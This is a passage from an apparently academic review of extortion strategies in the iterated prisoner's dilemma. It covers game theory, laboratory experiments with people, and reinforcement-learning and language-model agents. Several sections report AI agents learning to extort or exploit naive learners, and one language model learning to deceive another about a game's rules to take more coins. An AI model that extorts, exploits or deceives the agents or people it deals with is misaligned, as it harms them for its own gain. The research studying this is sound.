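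Win-stay, lose-shift drives extortioners out of large populations, but it isn't unbending in this game. The table gives the extortioner's payoff against four fixed opponents:

| χ | Generous reply (1, 1/4, 1, 1/4) | PSO Gambler | Win-stay, lose-shift | All C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.80 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 1.13 | 2.66 |

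After mutual defection, a win-stay, lose-shift player always cooperates. The extortioner defects and gets 3, and her opponent switches to defection. If she cooperates in the next round, she loses 1, while he counts the round as a win and defects again. Her cooperation therefore earns her nothing and delays his next cooperation by a round. Greedier extortioners make this mistake less often, and an All D player, who never makes it, averages 1.5 per round.

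The extortioner could earn 2 by cooperating steadily, but she cannot reach that payoff by adjusting the extortion factor χ. So a population of win-stay, lose-shift players can resist extortion without giving an individual extortioner any reason to relent.

Chen and Fu show that this changes in harsher games, where T + S < 2P. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, an extortioner with χ = 2 still enforces her two-to-one ratio against win-stay, lose-shift, but the ratio now applies to losses, so she loses 0.45 per round while her opponent loses 0.23.

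### Extortioners who adapt

If an extortioner keeps adjusting χ in whichever direction raises her payoff, and her opponent refuses to give in, χ falls towards 1. At χ = 1 she is playing tit for tat, and both players earn the full reward for mutual cooperation.

A companion paper, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023), widens her choice to any strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, including All D. Class D opponents lead her to full cooperation from any starting point. Class A opponents do so less reliably. Full cooperation is her best reply to all of them if b/c is at least 1.62 (the golden ratio), but she may not find it if she improves in small steps.

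Against the class A strategy (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4), with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who never forgives and returns less than a fifth of her opponent's cooperation does better by returning even less. She ends up at All D, earning 1.29 per round instead of the 2 she would have earned by cooperating. Every extortioner returns more than a third of the opponent's cooperation, so against this same strategy, all of them do better by becoming fairer.

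These results assume that the other player holds firm. Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds, and found that the slower one has the advantage, as with hosts and symbionts. If the other player adapts much faster than the extortioner, he gives in, as Press and Dyson described. At intermediate speeds the two enter a kind of arms race, in which he can still bring about a fair outcome if he stays partly unbending.

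### Who pays for refusal

Until the extortioner relents, the refuser earns less than he would by giving in. The next table compares the generous reply with All C (the differences use unrounded payoffs):

| χ | He earns by giving in | He earns by refusing | Cost to him | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.86 | 1.63 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
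| 10 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.64 |

For every point the other player gives up by refusing, the extortioner loses χ points, where χ is the extortion factor. The other player therefore gives up little by resisting a very greedy extortioner, just as a responder in the ultimatum game gives up little by rejecting a tiny offer.

He can recover what he loses by resisting only if she changes her strategy. If χ is 2 and she eventually agrees to a fair split, he gains 0.86 per round compared with giving in, so about six rounds of fair play make up for ten rounds of resistance. If she never changes, he loses 0.53 per round for as long as the game lasts.

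When players keep the same strategy throughout each game, extortioners never relent, so a player who refuses to give in is never repaid. Refusal still protects the population, since an extortioner with χ = 2 earns only 1.23 among players who use the generous reply. But All C players earn 2 from refusers, as refusers do from each other, and lose less to extortioners. In a large population of only these three types, selection therefore favours giving in over refusing whenever extortioners are present, and All C players benefit from the refusers' protection while taking smaller losses themselves.

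Refusers do worse than All C players against extortioners alone, but defectors can reverse this. Against All D, a refuser using the generous reply loses 0.25 per round, while an All C player loses 1. With an extortion factor of χ = 2, refusers do better than All C players once there are more than about seven defectors for every ten extortioners. Selection can therefore favor a strategy that resists extortion because the same strategy also limits losses to defectors.

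Chen and Fu tested several unbending strategies alongside an extortioner and other strategies in populations of 100, with Press and Dyson's payoffs. Tit for tat, PSO Gambler and a generous strategy were all more common than average, whether selection was weak or strong. Extortioners almost vanished under strong selection. In a direct contest between PSO Gambler and an extortioner with χ = 2, selection can favour PSO Gambler in any population of three or more. In a population of two, selection favours the extortioner, who gets 2.0 to PSO Gambler's 1.5.

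People who refuse to give in may also be following a learning rule, and selection can act on learning rules too. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of learner in donation games. Selfish learners adopt any small change of strategy that raises their own payoff. The other learners look mainly for changes that reduce inequality when the two players' payoffs are far apart, and for changes that raise the combined payoff when the payoffs are close.

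With b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6 percent of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation, while most pairs with at least one fairness-minded learner did. But fairness-minded learners did worse at first. When payoffs were compared after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selection favoured selfish learning. After about 60 steps, it favoured the fairness-minded rule, however rare that rule was at the start. Learners who cared only about fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs.

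### PSO Gambler on a network

In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) put PSO Gambler on a grid of 100 players, each with four neighbours. The other players used All C or extortion. At each step a random player died, and its neighbours competed to fill the empty place, with higher earners slightly more likely to succeed. The payoffs were again Press and Dyson's.

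With χ = 4, an extortioner gets 3.86 from an All C player but only 1.88 from PSO Gambler. Chen and colleagues' formulas show what this does to the chance of a takeover, which would be 1 percent for a neutral newcomer:

| Residents | Newcomer | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| All C | Extortioner | 0.92% |
| PSO Gambler | Extortioner | 0.71% |
| Extortioners | All C | 1.16% |
| Extortioners | PSO Gambler | 1.53% |

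Even All C does better than extortion here, because players on a grid often have neighbours of their own kind, which hurts extortioners. PSO Gambler does better still. In the long run, the three strategies have these shares:

| χ | PSO Gambler | All C | Extortioners | Extortioners without PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 37% | 23% | 40% |
| 4 | 39% | 36% | 25% | 44% |
| No upper limit | 39% | 33% | 28% | 50% |

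The last two columns exaggerate PSO Gambler's effect, since any third strategy would take some of the population. The share held by extortioners with χ = 4 is 11 percent below an equal split when they face only All C, and 24 percent below when PSO Gambler is also present. Greedier extortioners still gain a larger share of the population, but they take it from All C players.

PSO Gambler is more common than All C even though it earns less from extortioners, 1.22 compared with All C's 1.71 at χ = 4. Mutations are so rare in this model that the population usually contains at most two strategies, so All C players seldom benefit from PSO Gambler's resistance. Selection is also extremely weak, which keeps each strategy's share fairly close to a third. Chen and colleagues note that under stronger selection the strategies could coexist for so long that their formulas would no longer apply.

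### People who withhold cooperation

Laboratory experiments have tested whether people behave like Press and Dyson's adapting opponent. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports the first, in which 60 German students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last or whether their opponent was a person. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 per round and mutual defection €0.10.

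Each student faced one of four programs. All four made full cooperation the most profitable reply.

| Program | Factor χ | Probabilities of cooperating | Program earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0) | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | (0.857, 0, 0.786, 0) | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | (1, 0.077, 1, 0.154) | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364) | €0.237 |

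The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against extortionate programs and 68 percent against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity.

Refusing to give in reduced both sides' earnings. Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percent less earned €0.011 less per round and reduced the program's earnings by €0.029. The program's loss was 2.6 times the student's, close to its extortion factor of 3.

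Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski describe this as costly punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that a wish for equality had influenced them. Simple reciprocity could also explain much of the gap. Students cooperated 81 percent of the time after their opponent cooperated and 22 percent of the time after a defection. Someone who followed those two averages with no intention of punishing anyone would cooperate in about 37 percent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63 percent against the generous ones.

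However, a fixed rule doesn't explain how behaviour changed. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the two strong treatments, in which students cooperated about 31 percent of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three, cooperation had risen to 85 percent against generosity but only 33 percent against extortion, although both groups had the same financial incentive to learn to cooperate. In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, only fairness-minded learners, not selfish ones, reproduced the failure to cooperate fully with extortioners.

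### Knowing that the opponent is a program

A player who refuses to give in may hope to change the opponent's mind, which is impossible when the opponent is a computer program. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this matters, using the strong extortion and strong generosity programs from the earlier experiment. The researchers divided 256 students at Zhejiang University into eight groups of 32. The groups differed in which program they faced, whether they played 60 or 500 rounds, and whether they were told that they were playing against a program.

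| Rounds | Told about the program? | Which program earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generosity |
| 60 | Yes | No clear difference |
| 500 | No | Generosity, by a wider margin |
| 500 | Yes | Extortion |

In the last case, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Students cooperated about equally with both, 68 percent of the time with the extortionate program and 65 percent with the generous one, so the extortionate program earned more because it took a larger share. In the final 60 rounds it averaged 3.13, more than mutual cooperation pays.

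Extra time helped extortion only when students knew what they were playing against. Those who knew cooperated in 56 percent of the first hundred rounds and 76 percent of the last hundred, while those who didn't cooperated less and less with the extortioner over 500 rounds, so time alone doesn't explain the earlier result. Sixty rounds may be too few to work out the best reply to a program whose moves are partly random, which would explain why knowledge alone didn't help extortion win.

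The experiment doesn't show why it mattered that students knew they were playing a program. They may have realized that refusing to give in wouldn't change the program's strategy, or they may not have minded unequal treatment from a machine. Pairing students with a person who they could see was unable to change her strategy would separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat such a person like a computer.

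### A prize for finishing ahead

Neither experiment shows whether people would extort each other. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paired 102 students for 49 rounds, again with €0.30 for mutual cooperation and €0.10 for mutual defection. In some pairs, a player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 percent more than the partner. Mutual cooperation in all 49 rounds would have paid each player €14.70.

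| Who could win the bonus | Pairs | Cooperation | Average earnings per round, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 55% | €0.231 |
| One chosen player | 18 | 35% | €0.189 |
| Either player | 18 | 35% | €0.190 |

Becks and Milinski found that when there was no bonus, some players behaved generously but none seemed to extort. When one player could win a bonus, ten of the 18 chosen players finished far enough ahead to collect it, and several of them played much like extortioners. Their partners often defected in response, which cost the extortioners money. Even so, the extortioners were no more willing to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

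The bonus explains why the extortioners did not give in. A partner's refusal normally hurts an extortioner by lowering her payoff, but these extortioners also wanted to earn more than their partners. A partner could have prevented that by always defecting, but he would then have earned only €0.10 per round. Extortioners earned less than the generous players in pairs without an extortioner before the bonus was added, but much more afterward.

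These players weren't exact zero-determinant strategists. Becks and Milinski identified likely extortioners partly by whether they had finished at least 10 percent ahead, so the finding that extortioners outscored their partners is partly a result of how they were selected. The finding that pairs with a bonus cooperated less doesn't depend on that selection.

Partners were also less willing to play again with extortioners than with generous players. On a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all), they rated their wish to play again at 2.0 for generous players and 5.1 for extortioners who alone had been eligible for the bonus. Those extortioners were happy to continue, and rated their own wish to play with the same partners again at 2.75.

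### When the extortioner can find someone else

Refusing to give in is much less effective if the extortioner can replace the partner who refuses. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one student in each group, the central player, play 60 rounds with two partners at a time. In 29 groups, a third partner waited without earning anything, and every ten rounds the central player could swap him in. Another 17 groups had no substitute.

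The researchers counted a central player as an extortioner if she cooperated at least 10 percent less than her partners but still made cooperating more profitable for them than defecting. There were 13 extortioners in the 29 groups where the central player could replace a partner with a substitute, and one in the 17 groups without a substitute. In the groups with a substitute, extortioners earned 27.1 cents per game and other central players earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the partners of non-extortioners.

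Partners who cooperated half the time or less had a 51 percent chance of losing their place at each decision, compared with 17 percent for partners who cooperated more often. Refusing to give in now meant risking ten rounds without income, while the extortioner continued with someone more compliant. The few who tried to resist usually lost their place quickly. Extortioners still earned 27.1 cents, less than the 30 cents that steady mutual cooperation would have paid them. More than half of the central players who could replace their partners didn't extort.

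Milinski and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, studied another situation in which refusal is dangerous. Players had to raise a target sum together over ten rounds, and in one version elected representatives decided the contributions. If one representative contributes too little and the others refuse to make up the shortfall, the group may miss its target and everyone loses.

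### What the victim can observe

A player must be able to tell a greedy demand from a modest one to resist the first and tolerate the second. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) varied this ability in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, using a related game where only one player can profit by defecting on a cooperator. That player can extort by cooperating only part of the time. As long as he cooperates in more than a quarter of rounds, his partner still does better by cooperating.

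The partners changed every round. Some saw only what the potential extortioner had done in the previous round, and others saw how often he had cooperated so far. Partners who see only his last move can't tell whether a defection came from someone who cooperates three quarters of the time or someone who never does. If they don't punish it, he can defect every time, so they have to punish every defection. Partners who see how often he cooperates can accept 75 percent cooperation and punish anything lower.

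When players decided round by round, 10 of the 29 potential extortioners whose partners could see their record earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid. When they instead chose a fixed probability of cooperating in advance, 17 of the 29 did, and the most popular choice was 75 percent. None of the 27 whose partners saw only their last move earned more under either method. Many tried, but their partners stopped cooperating.

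## Extortion among AI agents that learn from each other

In Press and Dyson's simulations, the extortioner's victim kept adjusting his strategy in small steps to raise his own score. Many AI agents learn in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A naive learner does this as if the other players were fixed.

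Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. An untrained agent plays more or less at random, so its moves hardly depend on what its partner has just done. In the donation game, an agent gains by cooperating only if this raises its partner's chance of cooperating in return by more than c/b. Cooperating has almost no such effect on an untrained partner, so both agents learn to defect, and then neither can gain by changing alone.

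A learning-aware agent takes into account that its behaviour changes what its partner learns. Using this influence is called opponent shaping. An agent can use it to teach its partner to cooperate for both agents' benefit, but the agent can also learn to extort its partner, even when nobody has told it that extortion strategies exist.

### LOLA and M-FOS

Foerster and colleagues introduced an early method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An agent's expected payoff is V(x, y) when its own parameters are x and its partner's are y. A naive learner changes x to raise V(x, y), while a LOLA agent changes x to raise V(x, y + Δy), where Δy is the step it expects its partner to take next. Because Δy depends on x, the LOLA agent learns to steer its partner towards changes that raise its own payoff. Two LOLA agents often learned tit for tat, which Foerster and colleagues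 attributed to this look-ahead.

LOLA needs access to its partner's parameters and looks only a step or so ahead. It also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each then tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempt to shape it. Willi and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant" in *COLA* (2022).

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed the need to model how the partner learns. Their method, M-FOS, treats a whole series of games as one long game. The agent chooses a policy before each game, and its partner learns after each game. By trial and error, M-FOS learns to choose the policies that earn the most in total over 100 games. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, it could see its partner's current policy.

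Their payoffs are equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The average surpluses were:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's surplus | Second agent's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| M-FOS | Naive | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than if it had always defected. A true extortioner could not have caused this. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS did this by playing tit for tat until the learner cooperated consistently, then alternating between something like extortion and plain defection. The learner lagged behind because each update moved it only part of the way to its best reply.

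Lu and colleagues then removed the lag by giving M-FOS an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and work out the best reply before playing. M-FOS could no longer exploit slow adaptation, and it switched to extortion proper. Its policy kept the two payoffs in a nearly linear relation, as ZD extortion does, and earned a surplus of 1.29, which is what an extortioner with χ of about 3 would earn from an unconditional cooperator.

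The result against LOLA is less certain because it depended on the search method. Lu and colleagues tried two methods and reported the better score for each pairing. One method produced the exploitation shown in the table, and the other led to nearly equal cooperation.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, points out that M-FOS was given no information about ZD strategies beforehand. If Press and Dyson had published ten years later, a learning algorithm might have found extortion first.

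### From extortion to cooperation

It was still unclear why learning-aware agents, which extort naive learners, sometimes cooperate with each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found an explanation by studying agents simple enough for exact calculation. Each agent had a memory-one strategy plus a probability of cooperating in the first round, and the payoffs again used b = 2 and c = 1. Naive learners adjusted their strategies to increase their payoff in the current game. Learning-aware agents maximised their total payoff over the whole time a naive learner was adapting to them.

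First, the researchers trained learning-aware agents against naive learners only. The agents learned to extort, even when they started out always defecting. The researchers compared 64 of the learned policies with Press and Dyson's by finding the ZD extortion strategy that best fitted each one. The fit was good, whereas random strategies fitted badly. An exact match was unlikely, because the agents' training objective also includes their payoffs while the victim is still learning.

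Next, Meulemans and colleagues let two of these extortioners train against each other. Both became cooperative.

In groups trained from scratch, with 32 random starting points, learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other when the group included naive learners. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

The naive learners give other agents a reason to stop always defecting. When everyone always defects, nearly every small change of strategy leaves an agent's payoff the same or lowers it. The exception is to cooperate sometimes after DC, when the agent has defected and its partner has cooperated. A naive learner rewarded this way will cooperate more often. Agents that began by cooperating only 1 percent of the time first learned to shape naive learners like this, and later began to cooperate with each other. In a group without naive learners, no agent sees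 another learn during play, so none gets evidence that rewarding cooperation would raise its own payoff.

### Why the extortioners do not stay at zero

Two extortioners with fixed strategies earn nothing against each other, but two that learn can escape this outcome. Suppose both players use (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0) in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If one starts cooperating after a tenth of the other's defections, its payoff rises from 0 to 0.20 and the other's rises to 0.41. If the other then does the same, both earn 0.52.

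Extortion rewards the other player for cooperating, so two learners who extort each other both have a reason to cooperate more, as long as both continue to reward cooperation. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen found the same path from extortion to full cooperation in populations whose strategies change in small steps.

A learner keeps a change in strategy if it raises her own payoff, whatever her partner earns. The forgiving player therefore keeps her new strategy even though she gains only half as much as her partner. In a population of two where players imitate whoever earns more, the same strategy would be more likely to disappear than to spread.

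Meulemans and colleagues also found a case in which learners do get stuck with low payoffs. They varied how many steps ahead pairs of LOLA agents looked. Agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but those that looked many steps ahead, such as 20, earned low payoffs. When the researchers froze one of these low-payoff policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner, which shows that the agents had not simply learned to defect.

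A LOLA agent looking 20 steps ahead responds to a simulated partner that has already had time to give in, and ignores the extortion by its actual partner. Adding an ordinary learning step based on the partner's actual policy improved the agents' results. Mutual extortion therefore leads to cooperation only if each agent also responds to the extortion it faces.

### Neural networks that remember earlier games

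Meulemans and colleagues replaced the simple strategies with small neural networks that remember earlier games. Naive learners updated their policies after every batch of ten-round games, while learning-aware agents updated theirs only after 20 batches. Three quarters of the learning-aware agents' training partners were naive, and the agents had to infer each partner's type from its behaviour. The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners and cooperate with each other, much like the tournament strategies that extorted only weaker opponents.

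These results depended on the training method giving enough weight to each action's effect on later games. That effect is small because a naive learner that updates after a batch of 16 games is barely affected by any one of them. Meulemans and colleagues designed a method that gives it enough weight. Under the M-FOS training rule, which puts too much weight on the current game, the same networks all ended up defecting.

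They also tested the agents in a simple video game, in which two players pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Each player can also freeze the other for a few moments. Learning-aware agents got naive ones to do more of the cleaning. The naive agents still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods, because the players froze each other less and more apples grew. Two learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly.

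### Adapting within a single game

All these experiments divide agents into naive learners that update often and learning-aware agents that update rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this division is unnecessary. Their agents are sequence models, networks that choose each move based on the whole game so far. Training changes the models' parameters between games, but they can also adapt to a partner during a game without any parameter change, which is called in-context learning.

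Each game lasted 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as before. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy chosen at random, without knowing which it faced. Weis and colleagues trained some agents with a standard reinforcement-learning method and others with a method that trained a model to predict how games unfold and used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead. In ten runs with different random seeds, agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other.

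To find out why, the researchers went through the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent against random fixed strategies only. It learned to identify its partner's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting the way it adapted during each game.
3. They let two such extortioners train against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then strengthened this tendency from one game to the next.

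In the second stage, the new agent earned about 0.9 per round with the prediction method and about 1.25 with the standard one, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Weis and colleagues suspect that the agent earning 1.25 had found a more complicated strategy than extortion. The third stage was less reliable with the standard method, since some pairs moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection.

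Two further changes to the training each led to mutual defection. In one, the agents played only against other learning agents. In the other, they still met fixed strategies, but they knew from the start of each game which strategy or kind of agent they faced. An agent that never meets varied partners, or that knows each partner in advance, has no need to learn how to adapt during a game. Its partners then can't influence it by extortion, and the agents need that influence to reach cooperation.

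Being open to extortion helps agents cooperate, because an agent that can't be influenced gives its partner no reason to offer anything in return for its cooperation.

### Fast learners and slow learners

The naive learner is like the fast-evolving symbionts described earlier, and the learning-aware agent is like their slow-evolving host, which benefits from the Red King effect. *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes how M-FOS and similar methods usually work. The partner updates its parameters after every game, while the shaping agent keeps its own fixed until a whole series of games has ended.

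Hosts never play against other hosts, though, so they can keep extorting their symbionts as long as the symbionts adapt faster. Learning-aware agents in a mixed group do play each other, and when they do, neither adapts more slowly than the other. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, every agent adapts quickly within each game and learns slowly across many games, so each can extort the others and be extorted by them.

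Agents trained only against naive learners are poorly prepared for such meetings. Lu and colleagues obtained cooperation between two M-FOS agents by first training them with naive partners, then gradually replacing those partners with other M-FOS agents. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, compared the two kinds of training. M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners had nearly the lowest score of all the methods tested when they played copies of themselves, while those trained with gradual replacement cooperated almost fully.

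Lee and colleagues also trained a network to act as a learning rule, using Press and Dyson's payoffs. After each 20-round match, the network updates the agent's policy based on the agent's own experience. By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 93 percent of rounds and the agent in only 16 percent. A true extortioner would have to cooperate in more than a third of rounds to make steady cooperation worthwhile for its victim.

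The agent achieved this by changing its policy over time. When it used its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14 percent of rounds. Two copies of the agent reached 99.8 percent cooperation. This is weaker evidence that self-interest leads to cooperation than it might seem, because the researchers had trained the rule on the average of both agents' payoffs in matches between copies.

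Mutual pressure does not lead to cooperation in every game. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. Lu and colleagues set the payoff for a crash at −100. A LOLA agent tends to go straight to teach its partner to swerve, which works well against most learners. When two LOLA agents played each other, both went straight and their payoff averaged −86.

### Language models trained on the game

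Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found exploitation among language models too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, they adapted M-FOS-style training to gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. In each series, two copies played five games of 20 rounds. One copy updated after every game, while the other, the shaper, updated only at the end of the series and had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt.

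| Training | First model earned | Second model earned |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |

As with M-FOS, this goes beyond extortion, because the partner earned far less than the 1 point it could have had by always defecting. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply at first, then held it steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The partner may have failed to recover because a model that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defecting, and so has little chance to learn that defecting would earn it more.

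The shaper did about equally well whether its partner began by cooperating 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. A naive learner given a similar summary gained no such advantage, so the extra information in the shaper's prompt didn't explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that it earned most from mutual cooperation, it led its partner to cooperate in every run. They didn't test two shapers against each other, so their work doesn't show whether mutual extortion between language models turns into cooperation.

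Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used larger models and games with conversation in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They first trained models from several families with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model treats its partner as fixed. Most models were fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma at the start of training, but all ended up defecting.

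They then froze a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model against it in a game where two players divide coins. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values the coins ten times as much. The smaller model learned to take more than its share, sometimes by telling its partner that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. This deception differs from ZD extortion but exploits the same weakness that Weis and colleagues found in their frozen agent, which is that a fixed model adapts to its partner in predictable ways.

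Piche and colleagues also trained models with a form of opponent shaping called Advantage Alignment. The method reinforces actions that help the partner if the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has done worse. The resulting models cooperated with each other and punished greed. When the researchers froze one of these models and trained a new one to exploit it, the new model learned to cooperate, as an adapting extortioner does against an unbending opponent.

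The models trained with Advantage Alignment weren't fully protected. In the coin game, they earned 26.2 per round against greedy opponents, who earned 30.0. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 while the cooperators earned 37.1. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy models, and an attempt to repeat the training with a model from another family failed.

### Pairs, small networks and simple games

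Nearly all of these games have two players. Even in the mixed groups, agents meet in pairs, and Meulemans and colleagues' network experiments on the prisoner's dilemma had only four learning-aware agents. *Leading the Pack* is one of the few studies to extend opponent shaping to more players. An agent with many partners has less effect on what each of them learns, so both extortion and the pressure to cooperate could weaken.

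The agents are also small. Weis and colleagues' networks have a memory of 128 numbers, and the apple game is played on a grid of 20 squares. Garcia Segura and colleagues' language models can answer only with a single token, such as "C" or "D". Today's leading models are far larger and can negotiate, make promises and reason about a partner's motives, any of which could make extortion easier to carry out or to resist.

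Reaching cooperation also depends on conditions that developers may not reproduce. Weis and colleagues' agents needed varied partners whose identities they didn't know, and Meulemans and colleagues' needed naive learners in the group. Exploitation required only a partner that adapts and an agent with enough time to learn how to exploit it.

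## How language models behave against extortioners and in simulated populations

A language model in everyday use doesn't normally change its parameters while it plays, so an extortioner's success depends on how the model responds within a single game rather than on what it learns over thousands. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models against the four programs that Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had used with students: strong and mild extortion, and strong and mild generosity. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, with Press and Dyson's payoffs, which give each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

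Three of the five models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The other two were standard instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests. Jung and colleagues measured discrimination, which is how often a model cooperated with the generous programs minus how often it cooperated with the extortionate ones. They also measured how much less likely a model was to cooperate after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

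| Model | Type | Discrimination | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The reasoning models averaged +0.29 and the instruction-tuned models −0.03, compared with +0.34 for the students in the original experiment. But the two groups of models overlap, since Olmo, a reasoning model, discriminated less than Gemma, an instruction-tuned one.

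Against extortion, the reasoning models' payoffs clustered near those for mutual defection. The instruction-tuned models' payoffs varied more, and the extortionate program outscored them more often. Llama cooperated more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, which Jung and colleagues call "passive compliance".

A model can score well without recognising extortion. The extortionate programs start by defecting and never cooperate after mutual defection, while the generous ones start by cooperating. A tit for tat player, for example, would cooperate in every round with the generous programs but in only about 11 percent of rounds with the extortionate ones, and would therefore score +0.89.

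The reasoning models also scored lower because they refused to cooperate. In a long game against strong extortion, a player who always cooperates averages 1.91 points per round and the program averages 3.73, while mutual defection gives each player 1. Jung and colleagues had told the models to maximise their total score, and the best way to do that against a fixed program was to cooperate until close to the end.

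Qwen's written reasoning suggests why it defected anyway. In one example, it assumed that its opponent would cooperate with probability p, and calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1. Defecting is then better whatever p is. This is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the model's move affects what the program does next. Qwen's defection may therefore reflect short-sightedness rather than a refusal to accept an unfair deal.

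Jung and colleagues tried reminding models that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, but they tested this on only two models. Qwen's discrimination rose from +0.53 to +0.80, while Llama's barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. Their summary compares these results with the averages for each group, which makes the effect on reasoning models look larger than it was.

The reminder made Qwen cooperate more steadily with the generous programs. Its cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed quickly, even though cooperating would have raised its total there too.

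The prompt also stated the exact number of rounds, which the students hadn't known. None of the models had more than about 12 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading systems.

### What an extortioner would earn from larger models

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) studied more capable models but did not use extortionate opponents. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They labelled the moves L and R in the prompt and did not mention the prisoner's dilemma. The answers give a memory-one strategy for each model, which can be used to calculate how the model would do against an opponent it has not played.

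The next table does this for the strong extortion program (χ = 3), again with Press and Dyson's payoffs. The last column gives the largest population in which a single extortioner would earn more than residents who all use the model's strategy.

| Model | Strategy | Extortioner earns | Model earns | Extortioner ahead up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2.73 | 1.58 | M = 6 |
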